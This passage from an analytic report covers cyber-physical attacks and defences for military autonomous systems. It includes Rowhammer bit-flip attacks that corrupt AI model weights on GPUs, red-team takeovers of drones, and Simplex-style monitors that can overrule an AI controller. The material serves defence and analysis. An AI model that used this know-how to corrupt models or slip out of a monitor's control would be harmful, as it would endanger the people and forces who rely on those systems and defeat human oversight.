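An attacker can also corrupt the data in a working memory chip. AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep the model's weights in memory chips beside the processor. Each memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as an electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program uses some cells in a way that disturbs the charge in their neighbours until a neighbouring cell changes value. The attacker causes this hardware fault entirely with software.

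Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 of a kind common in workstations. They produced only eight wrong bits in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single wrong bit lowered the accuracy of five well-known image-recognition models by between 56% and 80%. These figures are probably percentage points, which would leave the models close to useless. AlexNet, the oldest of the five, normally gets only about 57% of the standard test pictures right, so even the smallest loss would remove nearly all of its accuracy.

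A single bit can have such a large effect because, in the 16-bit format that the researchers attacked, some of the bits set the size of a number, much as the exponent does in scientific notation. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.25 becomes 16,384. When the model multiplies its inputs by that weight, the result far outweighs everything else it has calculated. Changing one of the lowest bits would have little effect.

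The attack needs conditions that would be hard to meet on a battlefield. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the same GPU as the model, which can happen when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one card. The attacker's program and the model must also have data in the same section of memory. In the 2025 experiment, error correction was off. A drone's computer normally runs only its owner's software, and an opponent who can run a program on it has simpler ways to cause trouble. Most small onboard computers also use a different kind of memory, so these results do not directly apply to them. Shared servers in a headquarters or a commercial cloud are a more realistic target.

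Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The type on these cards repairs one wrong bit in each small block and detects but cannot repair two. Three wrong bits can go unnoticed, or the card can miscorrect the block to a different wrong value. Error correction would have dealt with the isolated faults of 2025, and NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence. The check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and can also slow the card.

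A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made that defence look much weaker. With error correction off, it raised the number of wrong bits on the same model of card, the A6000, from 16 to more than 114,000 per gigabyte. With so many wrong bits, two or three sometimes fell in the same block. With error correction on, the card met an error it could not repair about once an hour, which stopped all its work until a reset. The researchers also used such errors to gain full control of the computer. They estimate that a related card, the A5000, would stop every 20 minutes, but could not test this because their cloud provider did not let them switch error correction on.

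Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes. If the attack resumed after every reset and each recovery took that long, the A6000 would be out of service for a quarter of the time and the A5000 for half. The card also replaces each damaged row of memory with a spare. After 512 unrepairable errors, or nine in a single section of memory, it counts as defective. At one error an hour, a card would reach 512 errors in about three weeks.

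Error correction is still worth having, because a stopped model is usually less dangerous than one that gives wrong answers without anyone noticing. The card also counts the errors it repairs, so an administrator can, with very little effort, watch for a sudden rise as a warning sign. Giving sensitive work its own card keeps outsiders' programs off it, but the card will sometimes sit idle, and the organisation still has to control which of its own users can run programs there.

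A program can also compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy at regular intervals. Checking a ten-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes five seconds. If the check runs every minute, a corrupted model can give wrong answers for little more than a minute before somebody reloads it. The check takes computing time from the model, which may be too much for a tracker that has to keep up with a raid. The delay would hardly be noticeable in a decision-support system that prepares a report every few minutes.

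## In what order have cyber and physical attacks been used, and how much did the cyber part add?

Israel bombed Hezbollah's Redwan commanders three days after the pagers exploded, but when the opening attack is a cyberattack or jamming, the physical attack has usually followed within minutes or hours, or was already under way. Showing that the cyberattack or jamming helped the physical attack is much harder. It requires evidence that it worked, that the defenders lost something they were relying on, and that the physical attack would otherwise have gone worse. In the six cases below, public evidence seldom shows more than the first of these, and much of it comes from the attacking side.

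### Israel's strike in Syria, 2007

Shortly before midnight on 5 September 2007, eight Israeli fighter jets took off, flew north along the Mediterranean coast and turned east along the Syria-Turkey border. Between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m. they destroyed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. These times come from Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, which uses details that Israel's military censor released in 2018. All eight jets returned, although they were not stealth aircraft and Syria had a dense air-defence network.

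The best-known explanation is that Israel got inside that network. A month after the raid, ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* (2007) reported that people in the American aerospace industry and retired officers thought Israel had used something like Suter. Suter is an American system that enters an enemy's communications network, shows its operators what the enemy's sensors see, and can feed in false targets. Airforce Technology later reported that the jets first hit a radar site near the Turkish border with electronic attack and guided bombs, and that Syria's entire radar network crashed immediately afterwards for long enough to let them in and out.

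Nobody has proven that Israel used a cyber attack to crash the air-defence network in its 2007 strike on Al-Kibar. ABC News wrote that the mix of electronic methods Israel used was not known, and an Israeli defence official declined to explain it. The American sources behind the story described a technology that American companies had developed. *The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) quotes a simpler account, in which Israel blinded the radars with "standard electronic scrambling tools", meaning ordinary jamming. *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, labels some versions as speculation but lists the network crash as a result of the operation.

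The jets could also avoid radar without hacking by flying low, which the Israeli military said they did, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*. Because the earth curves, a radar on a ten-metre mast can detect an aircraft at 10,000 metres from more than 400 kilometres away, but one at 100 metres only from about 55. Syria first said that its defences had driven the intruders off, which would imply that it detected them, although it had good reason to save face. The jamming of one radar site is quite plausible, but the claim that a whole network was taken over rests on unnamed sources.

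### The Viasat attack, February 2022

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that malicious traffic began at 5:02 a.m. Kyiv time on 24 February and that the company's satellite modems started to drop off the network. From about 6:15, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline over 45 minutes because the intruder had sent them commands that overwrote part of their memory.

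MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) puts the attack before the invasion. Viasat's timeline fits better with Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, which puts the hack and the first missiles at around the same time. Russian missiles began to land at about 5 a.m., and most of the modems failed more than an hour after that. If Russia meant to cut off Ukrainian units' communications before the first strikes, the attack came late.

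The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network, according to a Viasat executive cited in CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. Only several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine. Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022) cites contracts, reviewed by Reuters, showing that Ukrainian military and police units used the network.

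The claim that this attack crippled Ukraine's army goes back to Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, who described a "really huge loss in communications" in March 2022. Months later he told Zero Day that he had meant only the satellite service. The army relied mainly on land lines, with satellite as a backup, and forces could still coordinate. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project that catalogues cyberattacks, also concludes that the effect on military and police communications was limited.

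Some readers objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would need satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Zhora stood by his account, though as a Ukrainian official he has a motive to play down a successful attack. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the army had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to matter greatly and that mobile phones kept working, which supports his account. Jamming caused the worst communications failure Zero Day describes, that of a tank brigade whose commander said its communications were "completely paralyzed".

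### A power cut during missile strikes, October 2022

On 10 October 2022, Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine. The same day, hackers switched off substations belonging to an organisation in one of the cities under attack. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram et al., 2023) describes the investigation by the security company Mandiant, which attributed the attack to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. The hackers had been in the network since June at the latest and may have had access to the substation controls for up to three months. One of their files dates from 23 September, 17 days before the outage.

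That delay made Mandiant think the hackers might have been waiting for a particular moment, but the company wrote that it "lack[ed] sufficient evidence to assess a possible link" with the missiles. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, goes further than Mandiant and describes Sandworm as coordinating the outage with the strikes.

The timing is unlikely to be pure coincidence. If the hackers had picked a day at random in the month after they were ready, they would have had about a one in thirty chance of hitting the first day of the strikes. But the two attacks could have had the same cause without being planned together. An explosion had damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea on 8 October, and President Putin presented the missile strikes as retaliation. Sandworm may also have received an order to retaliate with whatever it had ready.

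There is no evidence that the hack helped the missiles, which could hit a substation whether or not it was live. The hack could have added to the engineers' workload, but Mandiant could not measure even that. Its researcher Nathan Brubaker told The Record that the company couldn't separate the hack from the day's other events, which included emergency shutdowns lasting several hours (*Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes*, 2023).

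Two days later, the hackers ran software that erased data on the organisation's office computers but left the control system alone, although they had been trying to remove their traces from that system. Proska and colleagues suspect poor coordination between teams. If Sandworm's own teams did not work closely together, it is harder to assume that they worked closely with missile crews.

### Drones launched inside Iran, June 2025

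Israel opened its war on Iran on 13 June 2025 with strikes on nuclear sites, commanders and air defences. Israeli officials said afterwards that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled explosive drones and guided weapons into Iran, placed some of them near air-defence batteries, and used them as the jets attacked. They said other drones hit missile launchers near Tehran. The infiltration is well supported, since the Mossad released video and Iranian authorities later announced finding drone workshops, but the number of batteries the drones destroyed is an Israeli claim.

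Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024, and its jets might have got through without the drones. Still, the effect of blowing up a battery from close by is easier to establish than the effect of a suspected hack on a radar. No cyberattack on Iranian air defences in the opening hours of that war has been confirmed.

A cyberattack reportedly came later, when American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. US Cyber Command disrupted Iranian missile defences to support the bombers, according to Matishak, in *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran* adds that the Space Force's electronic-warfare units helped protect them. Israel had already been bombing Iran for nine days, so it is nearly impossible to tell from public sources how much the cyberattack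 added.

### The raid on Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that as the helicopters approached Venezuela, the United States "began layering different effects" from Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies, and that aircraft struck air defences (Defense One (2026)). Breaking Defense (2026) understood him to mean that the non-kinetic effects came before the escort aircraft opened fire. The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. local time. No official has published the interval between the non-kinetic effects and the first strikes, but on this account it was probably minutes.

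President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* cites a New York Times report in which officials said cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted radars. But Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, located two damaged substations in the city. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes a third at a military base, as well as large bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks. Engineers who looked at the pictures thought the damage could explain the outages without any hacking. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly confirmed a cyberattack on the grid at that point.

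Both sides of this argument cite how long the power took to return. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), a former Air Force cyber officer points out that the lights went off at once and that several substations were back within two hours. He thinks bombed equipment would have taken longer to restore. In CyberScoop, a Venezuelan systems engineer says the affected areas were dark for a couple of hours, which experts consider typical of physical damage because they would expect power to return within minutes after a pure cyberattack.

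A two-hour outage could have other causes too. A utility can sometimes route power around a wrecked substation, and RUSI also mentions graphite bombs, which short-circuit power lines without destroying much. Different districts may have lost power for different reasons, so the length of the outage doesn't show what caused it.

The raid needed the air defences out of action, and RUSI argues that jamming or bombs could achieve that whether or not hackers cut the power. Venezuela's power system had been failing for years, and nobody outside the country knows how many of its air-defence systems worked. Darkness may have made the defenders' job harder, but there is no published evidence that it stopped any Venezuelan unit from acting.

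### The opening of the Iran war, February 2026

On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Caine made the largest claim for cyber operations. He said that Space Command and Cyber Command had been "first movers" and had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". He gave little detail, according to Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026).

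Iran did respond. It struck at American bases in Bahrain, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, and within days its drones had damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Caine qualified his claim with the word "effectively", and the attacks may have made the retaliation slower or less organised than Iran had planned. Launch crews could also have been following orders issued before the war, in which case cutting their communications would not have stopped them. It is also hard to tell how much cyber attacks reduced Iran's ability to see, because American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a radar that went silent that day may have been hacked, jammed or bombed.

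The internet blackout in Iran, during which connectivity fell to 4% of its normal level, is weak evidence for the claim about coordination because the Iranian government appears to have caused most of it. *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the blackout largely to the government, which had already restricted the internet during protests in January, and lists strikes on fibre-optic cables as a possible partial cause. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) dates the government's nationwide shutdown to about four hours into the attack.

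The blackout therefore doesn't support Caine, but it doesn't refute him either, because the 4% describes the public internet and an army may have its own lines. Williams (2026), in *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield*, points out that such shutdowns make it difficult to tell a government's restrictions from an enemy's attack. Interference with satellite navigation in the Gulf is also hard to attribute. CSIS reports that it affected more than 1,100 ships, while Williams writes of 1,100 instances, and neither could say who was responsible.

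The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, is better evidence than the general claims because the account specifically connects the cyber operation to the strike. Uren summarises a Financial Times report that Israel used hacked traffic cameras and mobile networks to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials at his compound. A cyber operation then disrupted the phone system nearby so that his guards could not receive a warning. However, the account comes from unnamed sources, and nobody has shown that a warning was on its way or would have arrived in time.

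Finding him mattered more than silencing the phones. Uren and RUSI both write that intelligence about the meeting determined when the operation began, and RUSI adds that part of it came from a CIA human source.

Shortly after the first bombs fell, attackers also sent messages through a hacked prayer app with more than five million downloads, including one that called on soldiers to lay down their weapons. As with the fake Zelensky video, there is no public sign that any soldiers did.

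In April, Senator Jack Reed said the Senate Armed Services Committee had received a closed briefing on the cyber activities in the June 2025 strikes and the Caracas raid, according to the transcript *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026). The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, called cyber capabilities "a force multiplier unlike any other". He may be right, but outsiders cannot check his claim.

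### The six cases compared

| Case | Cyber or electronic part | Physical part | Interval | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2007 | Jamming or network attack on radars | Bombs on a radar site, then on the reactor | Under an hour | The jets got through, but low flight or ordinary jamming could explain it |
| Viasat, February 2022 | More than 40,000 modems disabled | Missile strikes and invasion | Roughly simultaneous | Weak, since land lines and mobile phones still worked |
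| Ukraine, October 2022 | Substations switched off | Missile strikes over several days | Same day | None that separates the hack from the strikes |
| Iran, June 2025 | None confirmed at the opening; one reported before the US strikes | Drones launched inside Iran, and air strikes | Nearly simultaneous, by Israeli accounts | Fairly good for the drones, unclear for the later cyberattack |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Reported attacks on power and radars | Strikes on air defences and substations, then a helicopter raid | Probably minutes | Disputed, because physical damage could explain the outages |
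| Iran, February 2026 | Phones near Khamenei's compound; communications and sensors, by the US account | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Not published | Plausible at the compound, unproven for the country |

### First-strike aid or sustained tool?

Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks are useful mainly in the first hours of a war or throughout it, and RUSI's commentary on Iran treats the question as open. It says that in Ukraine and Venezuela, cyber effects mattered most at the start, when the attacker controlled the conditions. But Caine described a "continuous layering" of effects over the first 57 hours of the campaign against Iran.

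Uren expects the advantage to fade quickly. Israeli sources told the Financial Times that hacked cameras are most useful for learning people's routines, but bombing disrupts those routines and sends leaders into bunkers. Uren also suggests that the better a cyber campaign works, the more likely the victim is to do something drastic, such as shutting down its own internet.

The evidence for his four-hour figure is weaker than his article's title suggests. He himself doubts that the shutdown was only a response to hacking, since the Iranian government also shuts down the internet during protests. And shutting down the public internet would not necessarily end an attacker's access to a military network.

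Much of the disagreement disappears if access and damage are considered separately. In February 2022, the attackers took a couple of hours to disable the modems, but customers needed replacements, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. The attackers also flooded the company's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, which kept disconnected modems from reconnecting, and such floods continued for several weeks. A short attack can have a long effect if somebody has to handle each device to repair the damage. The outages in Caracas, whatever caused them, ended much sooner in some areas.

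Repeating a cyberattack is harder than repeating an air strike. Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have needed as little as two months to develop its attack on the substations, which they consider fast. A team working at that pace could manage six such attacks a year, while a missile unit with enough missiles can strike again the next day. Using secret access also tends to reveal it, so an attacker with few ways in has good reason to save them for when surprise matters most. This probably explains much of the pattern RUSI describes.

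Spying is less likely to stop when fighting starts. RUSI expects cyber intelligence to be as important as disruption during a campaign. This is consistent with what the Israeli sources said about cameras, since access to a command network would still be useful after everyone had gone to the bunkers.

### Which lessons carry over to autonomous systems?

None of the six cases includes a publicly known attack on a military AI model or on a fleet of uncrewed systems. The targets were modems, substations, phone networks and radars with human crews. AI appears only on the attackers' side. Williams cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped American forces select targets in Iran.

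The Viasat attack offers the closest parallel, because it also cut the remote connection to nearly 6,000 German wind turbines, which kept running. A machine with its own controller can therefore continue without its command link. This is weak evidence that a drone would do as well, because a turbine stays in place and does not have to recognise anything.

The lesson about modems applies more directly. An uncrewed boat or a long-range drone with a satellite terminal depends on the same kind of device, and an attacker who erases the terminal's settings leaves the vehicle with only its lost-link behaviour. If a force had 300 such vehicles and a technician needed an hour to replace each terminal, ten technicians working ten hours a day would finish in three days, provided the vehicles had returned and spares were in stock. They could not replace the terminal on a boat drifting 200 kilometres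 out at sea.

Headquarters and fixed batteries can rely on land lines, as Ukraine did, but vehicles can do so only in part. A drone on a fibre-optic cable has a similar wired link within the cable's length, while other aircraft have to fall back on a second radio or their own software.

The way Israel got its drones into place in Iran implies fairly directly that unattended air defences would need protection on the ground, though no public case has tested this. A sentry may spot someone approaching a crewed battery at night, but an automated launcher with nobody near it would need cameras, fences or patrols instead.

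The effect of a blinding attack on automated air defences is much less certain. When a crewed battery loses its radar picture, the officer can telephone the next battery or look at the sky. Software has only the inputs that its designers connected. With several kinds of sensor, it might detect a blank or false radar picture sooner than a tired crew would, but with only one, it might fire at false targets, or hold fire, without anyone realising why. The claims about Syria and Iran concern radars with human operators, so they don't show how an automated system would respond.

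### Warning signs and recovery time

In two of the cases, defenders had signs of trouble before the attack. Sandworm was inside the Ukrainian network for at least three months before it cut the power. On the evening before the invasion, an attacker tried and failed to log in to Viasat's systems, then a few hours later found a password that worked. Hackers were also erasing Ukrainian government computers before the Viasat modems failed. For Caracas, a retired American admiral told CyberScoop that finding the cyber targets would have taken months, while preparing the physical ones would have taken days. If he is right, the digital preparations would give defenders the earlier warning.

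In a quiet month, any of these signs is only weak evidence of a coming attack. Suppose a headquarters sees suspicious logins on one ordinary day in 20, and on half of the days that precede an attack. If the chance of an attack tomorrow is one in 1,000, a suspicious login raises it to only about 1%. If enemy troops are massing at the border and the chance is one in ten, the same login raises it to about 53%. Network defenders therefore need to know what border observers are seeing.

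At 53%, the sensible response is to take steps that need few resources and are easy to undo, such as testing the backup link, moving spare terminals to the units that would need them and recalling vehicles that can't manage without a connection. The Israeli drones show that some attack preparations leave no trace on a network. Police and base security have to look for hidden workshops and smuggled parts, and their reports should go to the same desk as the network warnings.

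How quickly defenders must recover depends on how long the attacker needs. In Syria the bombing was over within 13 minutes, so a radar network that restarted in half an hour would have been too late. In a short raid, what matters most is how quickly defenders can switch to a working backup, as Ukraine could with its land lines. In a longer war, full repair matters more, and Viasat's experience suggests planning for it to take weeks.

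Defenders can shorten those weeks by restoring terminals in their own workshops from a trusted copy of the software, which saves the shipping time. Viasat said a factory reset would fully restore its modems, but Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said they "had to go back to the factory". Defenders should also practise recovering under continued attack, because a server restarted during a flood of requests may fail again immediately.

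Ukraine's cybersecurity agency blamed the October 2022 intrusion on poor separation between office computers and the systems that control the equipment. Fixing that beforehand is cheaper than cleaning up after an intrusion, but it would not protect a substation from gunfire. CyberScoop warns that treating the Caracas blackout as mainly the result of a cyberattack could steer money towards digital defences and leave substations, power lines and transformers underprotected against physical attack.

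## How are vehicles and their links protected?

Vehicles can seldom fall back on land lines as Ukraine's headquarters did, so most of their protection has to be on board. Encrypted and authenticated commands keep outsiders from giving orders. Jam-resistant radios and alternative navigation keep a vehicle in touch and on course. Partitions in the software confine an intruder who gets in anyway, and a small trusted monitor can overrule the other software when it does something dangerous. In the best public test of partitions, part of a US programme, professional hackers tried to take over a helicopter in flight.

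### Orders, old messages and keys

Many small drones neither encrypt their messages nor authenticate the sender by default. The current version of MAVLink, a protocol common on such drones, offers message signing only as an option and does not encrypt messages, although Rout and Kumar cite MAVLink as a protocol that provides both encryption and authentication. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) treats MAVLink's security flaws as a problem that other software has to offset.

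An attacker who can't forge an order may still record a genuine one and send it again. To prevent this, the sender numbers every message and covers the number with the authentication code, and the drone rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. If the attacker recorded "return to base" as message 412 and the drone has reached 430, the drone rejects the copy. The drone has to keep its count through a restart or agree on a new key each time it starts, because otherwise it would accept old recordings.

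Numbering does not stop an attacker who blocks an order and delivers it late, because the drone has not seen that order before. Orders therefore also need an expiry time, and the drone needs a clock. Many drones take the time from navigation satellites, whose signals an opponent may be jamming. But an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts in a million is wrong by less than two seconds after a day, which is accurate enough for orders that expire after ten seconds.

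Legitimate senders should have different powers. A NATO standard, STANAG 4586, lets any compliant ground station control any compliant aircraft but gives stations different levels of authority. For example, one may steer the camera and another may change the route. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, used automated proofs to check that their helicopter's design ignored stations without the required level. They assumed that an authorised user may issue any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, and saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over that user's identity.

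The keys therefore matter as much as the cryptography, and they are hard to manage in the field. Suppose a brigade has 200 drones and five ground stations. A single key for all of them is easy to load, but an opponent who extracts it from one crashed drone can command the other 199. At two minutes a drone, replacing the key takes a technician more than six and a half hours. A separate key for each pairing of drone and station limits the loss to one drone, but the brigade then has 1,000 keys to create, deliver and track. Keys that expire after 12 hours would make a captured drone's key worthless by the next day, but they would also ground the drones of a unit that had been out of touch with headquarters for 13 hours.

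### Radios and navigation under jamming

A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second, in an order shared only by the two ends of the link. A jammer that cannot predict the order has to spread its power over all the channels. With 100 channels, only 1% of that power lands on the channel in use.

Distance can cancel this advantage. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if the operator is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally strong jammer is one kilometre away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Hopping over 100 channels then only offsets that difference. An antenna that listens in the operator's direction also helps, but it adds weight and must stay pointed at the operator as the drone turns. Jam-resistant links also tend to carry less data, so an operator may lose the video but still be able to order the drone home. If the radio spreads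 each message over 200 milliseconds to survive short gaps, an interceptor flying at 60 metres a second covers 12 metres before it can act on an order.

Jam-resistant radios don't help a drone that has lost its satellite position. Inertial sensors can take over, but their errors grow over time, and a heading that is wrong by one degree puts the drone about 350 metres off course after 20 kilometres. Matching camera images to a stored map corrects this drift, though it works poorly over water, fresh snow or fog. Comparing several sources also exposes crude spoofing. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres in a second and the inertial sensors register no such movement, the drone should ignore the satellites. Spoofing that shifts the position slowly, within the inertial sensors' plausible drift, is much harder to detect.

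Backup hardware shortens a drone's flight time because it adds weight and uses power. A hypothetical two-kilogram quadcopter might use 200 watts to hover and stay up for 30 minutes. Adding a second computer that weighs 200 grams and draws 15 watts would reduce its flight time to a little over 24 minutes. About four of the lost minutes come from the weight and less than two from the electricity, because the power needed to hover rises faster than the weight. The same computer would barely affect a large aircraft's flight time.

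### Two links and one ground station

If two links each fail 10% of the time, independently, both are down 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If both pass through one ground station that fails 5% of the time, the vehicle is connected only when the station and at least one link are working, so it has no connection 5.95% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.99). The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

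| Arrangement | Chance of no connection |
|---|---|
| Two links, a station that never fails | 1% |
| Two links, one station that fails 5% of the time | 5.95% |
| Three links, the same single station | 5.1% |
| Two links, each with its own station | 2.1% |
| Two links, either of which can use either station | 1.25% |

A third link through the same station reduces the risk by less than one percentage point. A second station reduces it by nearly four points, or almost five if both links can reach it. Rout and Kumar list ordinary radio, mobile phone networks, WiFi, mesh networks and satellites as possible links. Using two different types makes it less likely that one cause will disable both, but a buyer still has to check that the satellite terminal and the mobile modem don't share a power supply.

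If an opponent manages to jam both links together on 3% of missions, the 1% in the first row becomes almost 4%.

### The helicopter the red team could not take over

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to confine intruders who had already got past the link. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it from 2012 to 2016, with a last demonstration in 2017, according to *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025). The researchers worked on a hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter of about two tonnes that can fly with or without a pilot.

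DARPA first hired a red team, testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, to test the unmodified aircraft. The testers took over the quadcopter in several ways and compromised the helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory faults involving other suppliers' components. DARPA's own account, *HACMS*, adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the new software, says the testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

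Each aircraft carries two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. The helicopter's original mission software was a single 87,000-line program running on Linux, without strong isolation between its parts.

The rebuilt mission computers ran on seL4, a microkernel (an operating system core reduced to the minimum). Its roughly 10,000 lines of code have been formally verified, which means a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the code behaves as its specification requires. Unlike testing, the proof covers every possible input. Further proofs show that a program in one partition can't read or change data in another unless the designers have allowed it.

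Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes a mission computer with two partitions, one for the code that talked to the ground station and the flight computer, and the other for the camera software on Linux. On the quadcopter, a single small component held the cryptographic keys and was the only route to the flight computer. Orders from the ground had to pass its check, and the camera software could reach only that component.

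The quadcopter's developers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. Boeing's engineers could not start over with the helicopter, so they changed it in stages. They first ran the old mission software unchanged in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This step added no security by itself. They then split the software into separate parts with narrow connections between them and rewrote the critical parts in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system without such proofs, because the mission computer now stood between it and the outside world.

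The red team then had six weeks and all the documentation and source code, but failed to break in. DARPA next gave the testers full administrator rights inside the camera partition, access that a real attacker would have to gain, and they could not break out of the partition. In February 2017 the helicopter flew from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, during two cyberattacks. Rogue camera software tried to change its route, and a virus from a device plugged into a maintenance port tried to spread from the data-logging software. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to operate safely. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls, while DARPA says two test pilots were aboard.

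The testers never reached the flight computer, the keys or the route. But they had full control of the camera partition and could send false data from it to the software that manages the mission. That software checked the data, which worked for a camera that tracked simple objects. An AI model's output would be harder to check, for example if the model reported a truck where there was a shed.

Nearly everything public about these tests comes from DARPA or the developers, but the conditions favoured the attackers, which makes the result more convincing. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA later took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON, in August 2021. *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how attackers got into a conventional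 version through the camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the drone to their own base. The rebuilt version withstood attack, but conference visitors had far less time and inside knowledge than the red team, so their failure adds little evidence.

### What the proofs leave out

DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The guarantee applies to the kernel and assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe. Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts data in memory chips, breaks that assumption. The developers call the connection between their proofs and the security of the whole aircraft informal, and the tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified.

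From the start, the scope excluded jamming and flooding the radio with messages, since no software can keep an opponent off the airwaves. The proofs also exclude timing channels, through which one program can learn about another from how long operations take. In September 2026, *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) was still describing the next steps towards verified protection against timing channels.

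### Verified software since HACMS

The approach has spread slowly. DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, report that in a 2024 test a red team hacked an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, but could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. They describe the successes of the past decade as "disparate, small-scale" and largely unused by the armed services.

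The main contractor from HACMS now leads a project to bring the method to drones that work in groups. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes mission software that ran unmodified on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission with several simulated drones and one real computer in the loop. The software needed several processor cores to run fast enough, but seL4's multicore support was unfinished, so two of the applications ran outside the protected computer.

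A larger trial began in June 2025, when the US Air Force chose its MQ-9 Reaper drone for a project of about 24 months, so results should arrive around the middle of 2027. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) gives testing as a reason for the effort. A typical software upgrade on an older weapon can need 12 to 18 months of testing, and the tools may move some of that work into development. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* also describes smaller projects with a red-team assessment before and after the change, which should give better evidence than a demonstration of the finished product alone.

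Some verified software is in service. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2021) lists a secure communication device used by Australian and British forces. Albon reports that some of DARPA's tools have entered Pentagon procurement programmes, though adoption was limited in early 2025. By 2026 there was no public evidence that any fleet of armed drones was flying operationally on verified mission software.

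Mills and colleagues report that DARPA estimates broad use of these methods could remove 80% to 90% of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. DARPA is promoting its own tools, and its estimate is for familiar software flaws. Proving that the program running a neural network never overruns its memory does not show that the network will recognise a truck.

### A monitor that can overrule the rest

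Nobody can yet prove much about a large AI model that steers a drone, but a short, separate program can check whether each of the model's actions stays within fixed limits. In a design called Simplex, complex software flies the vehicle, and a switch hands control to a simple, trusted controller if the vehicle gets close to an unsafe state. The switch has to sit between the complex software and the motors, in its own partition or on its own chip, so that an intruder can't bypass it.

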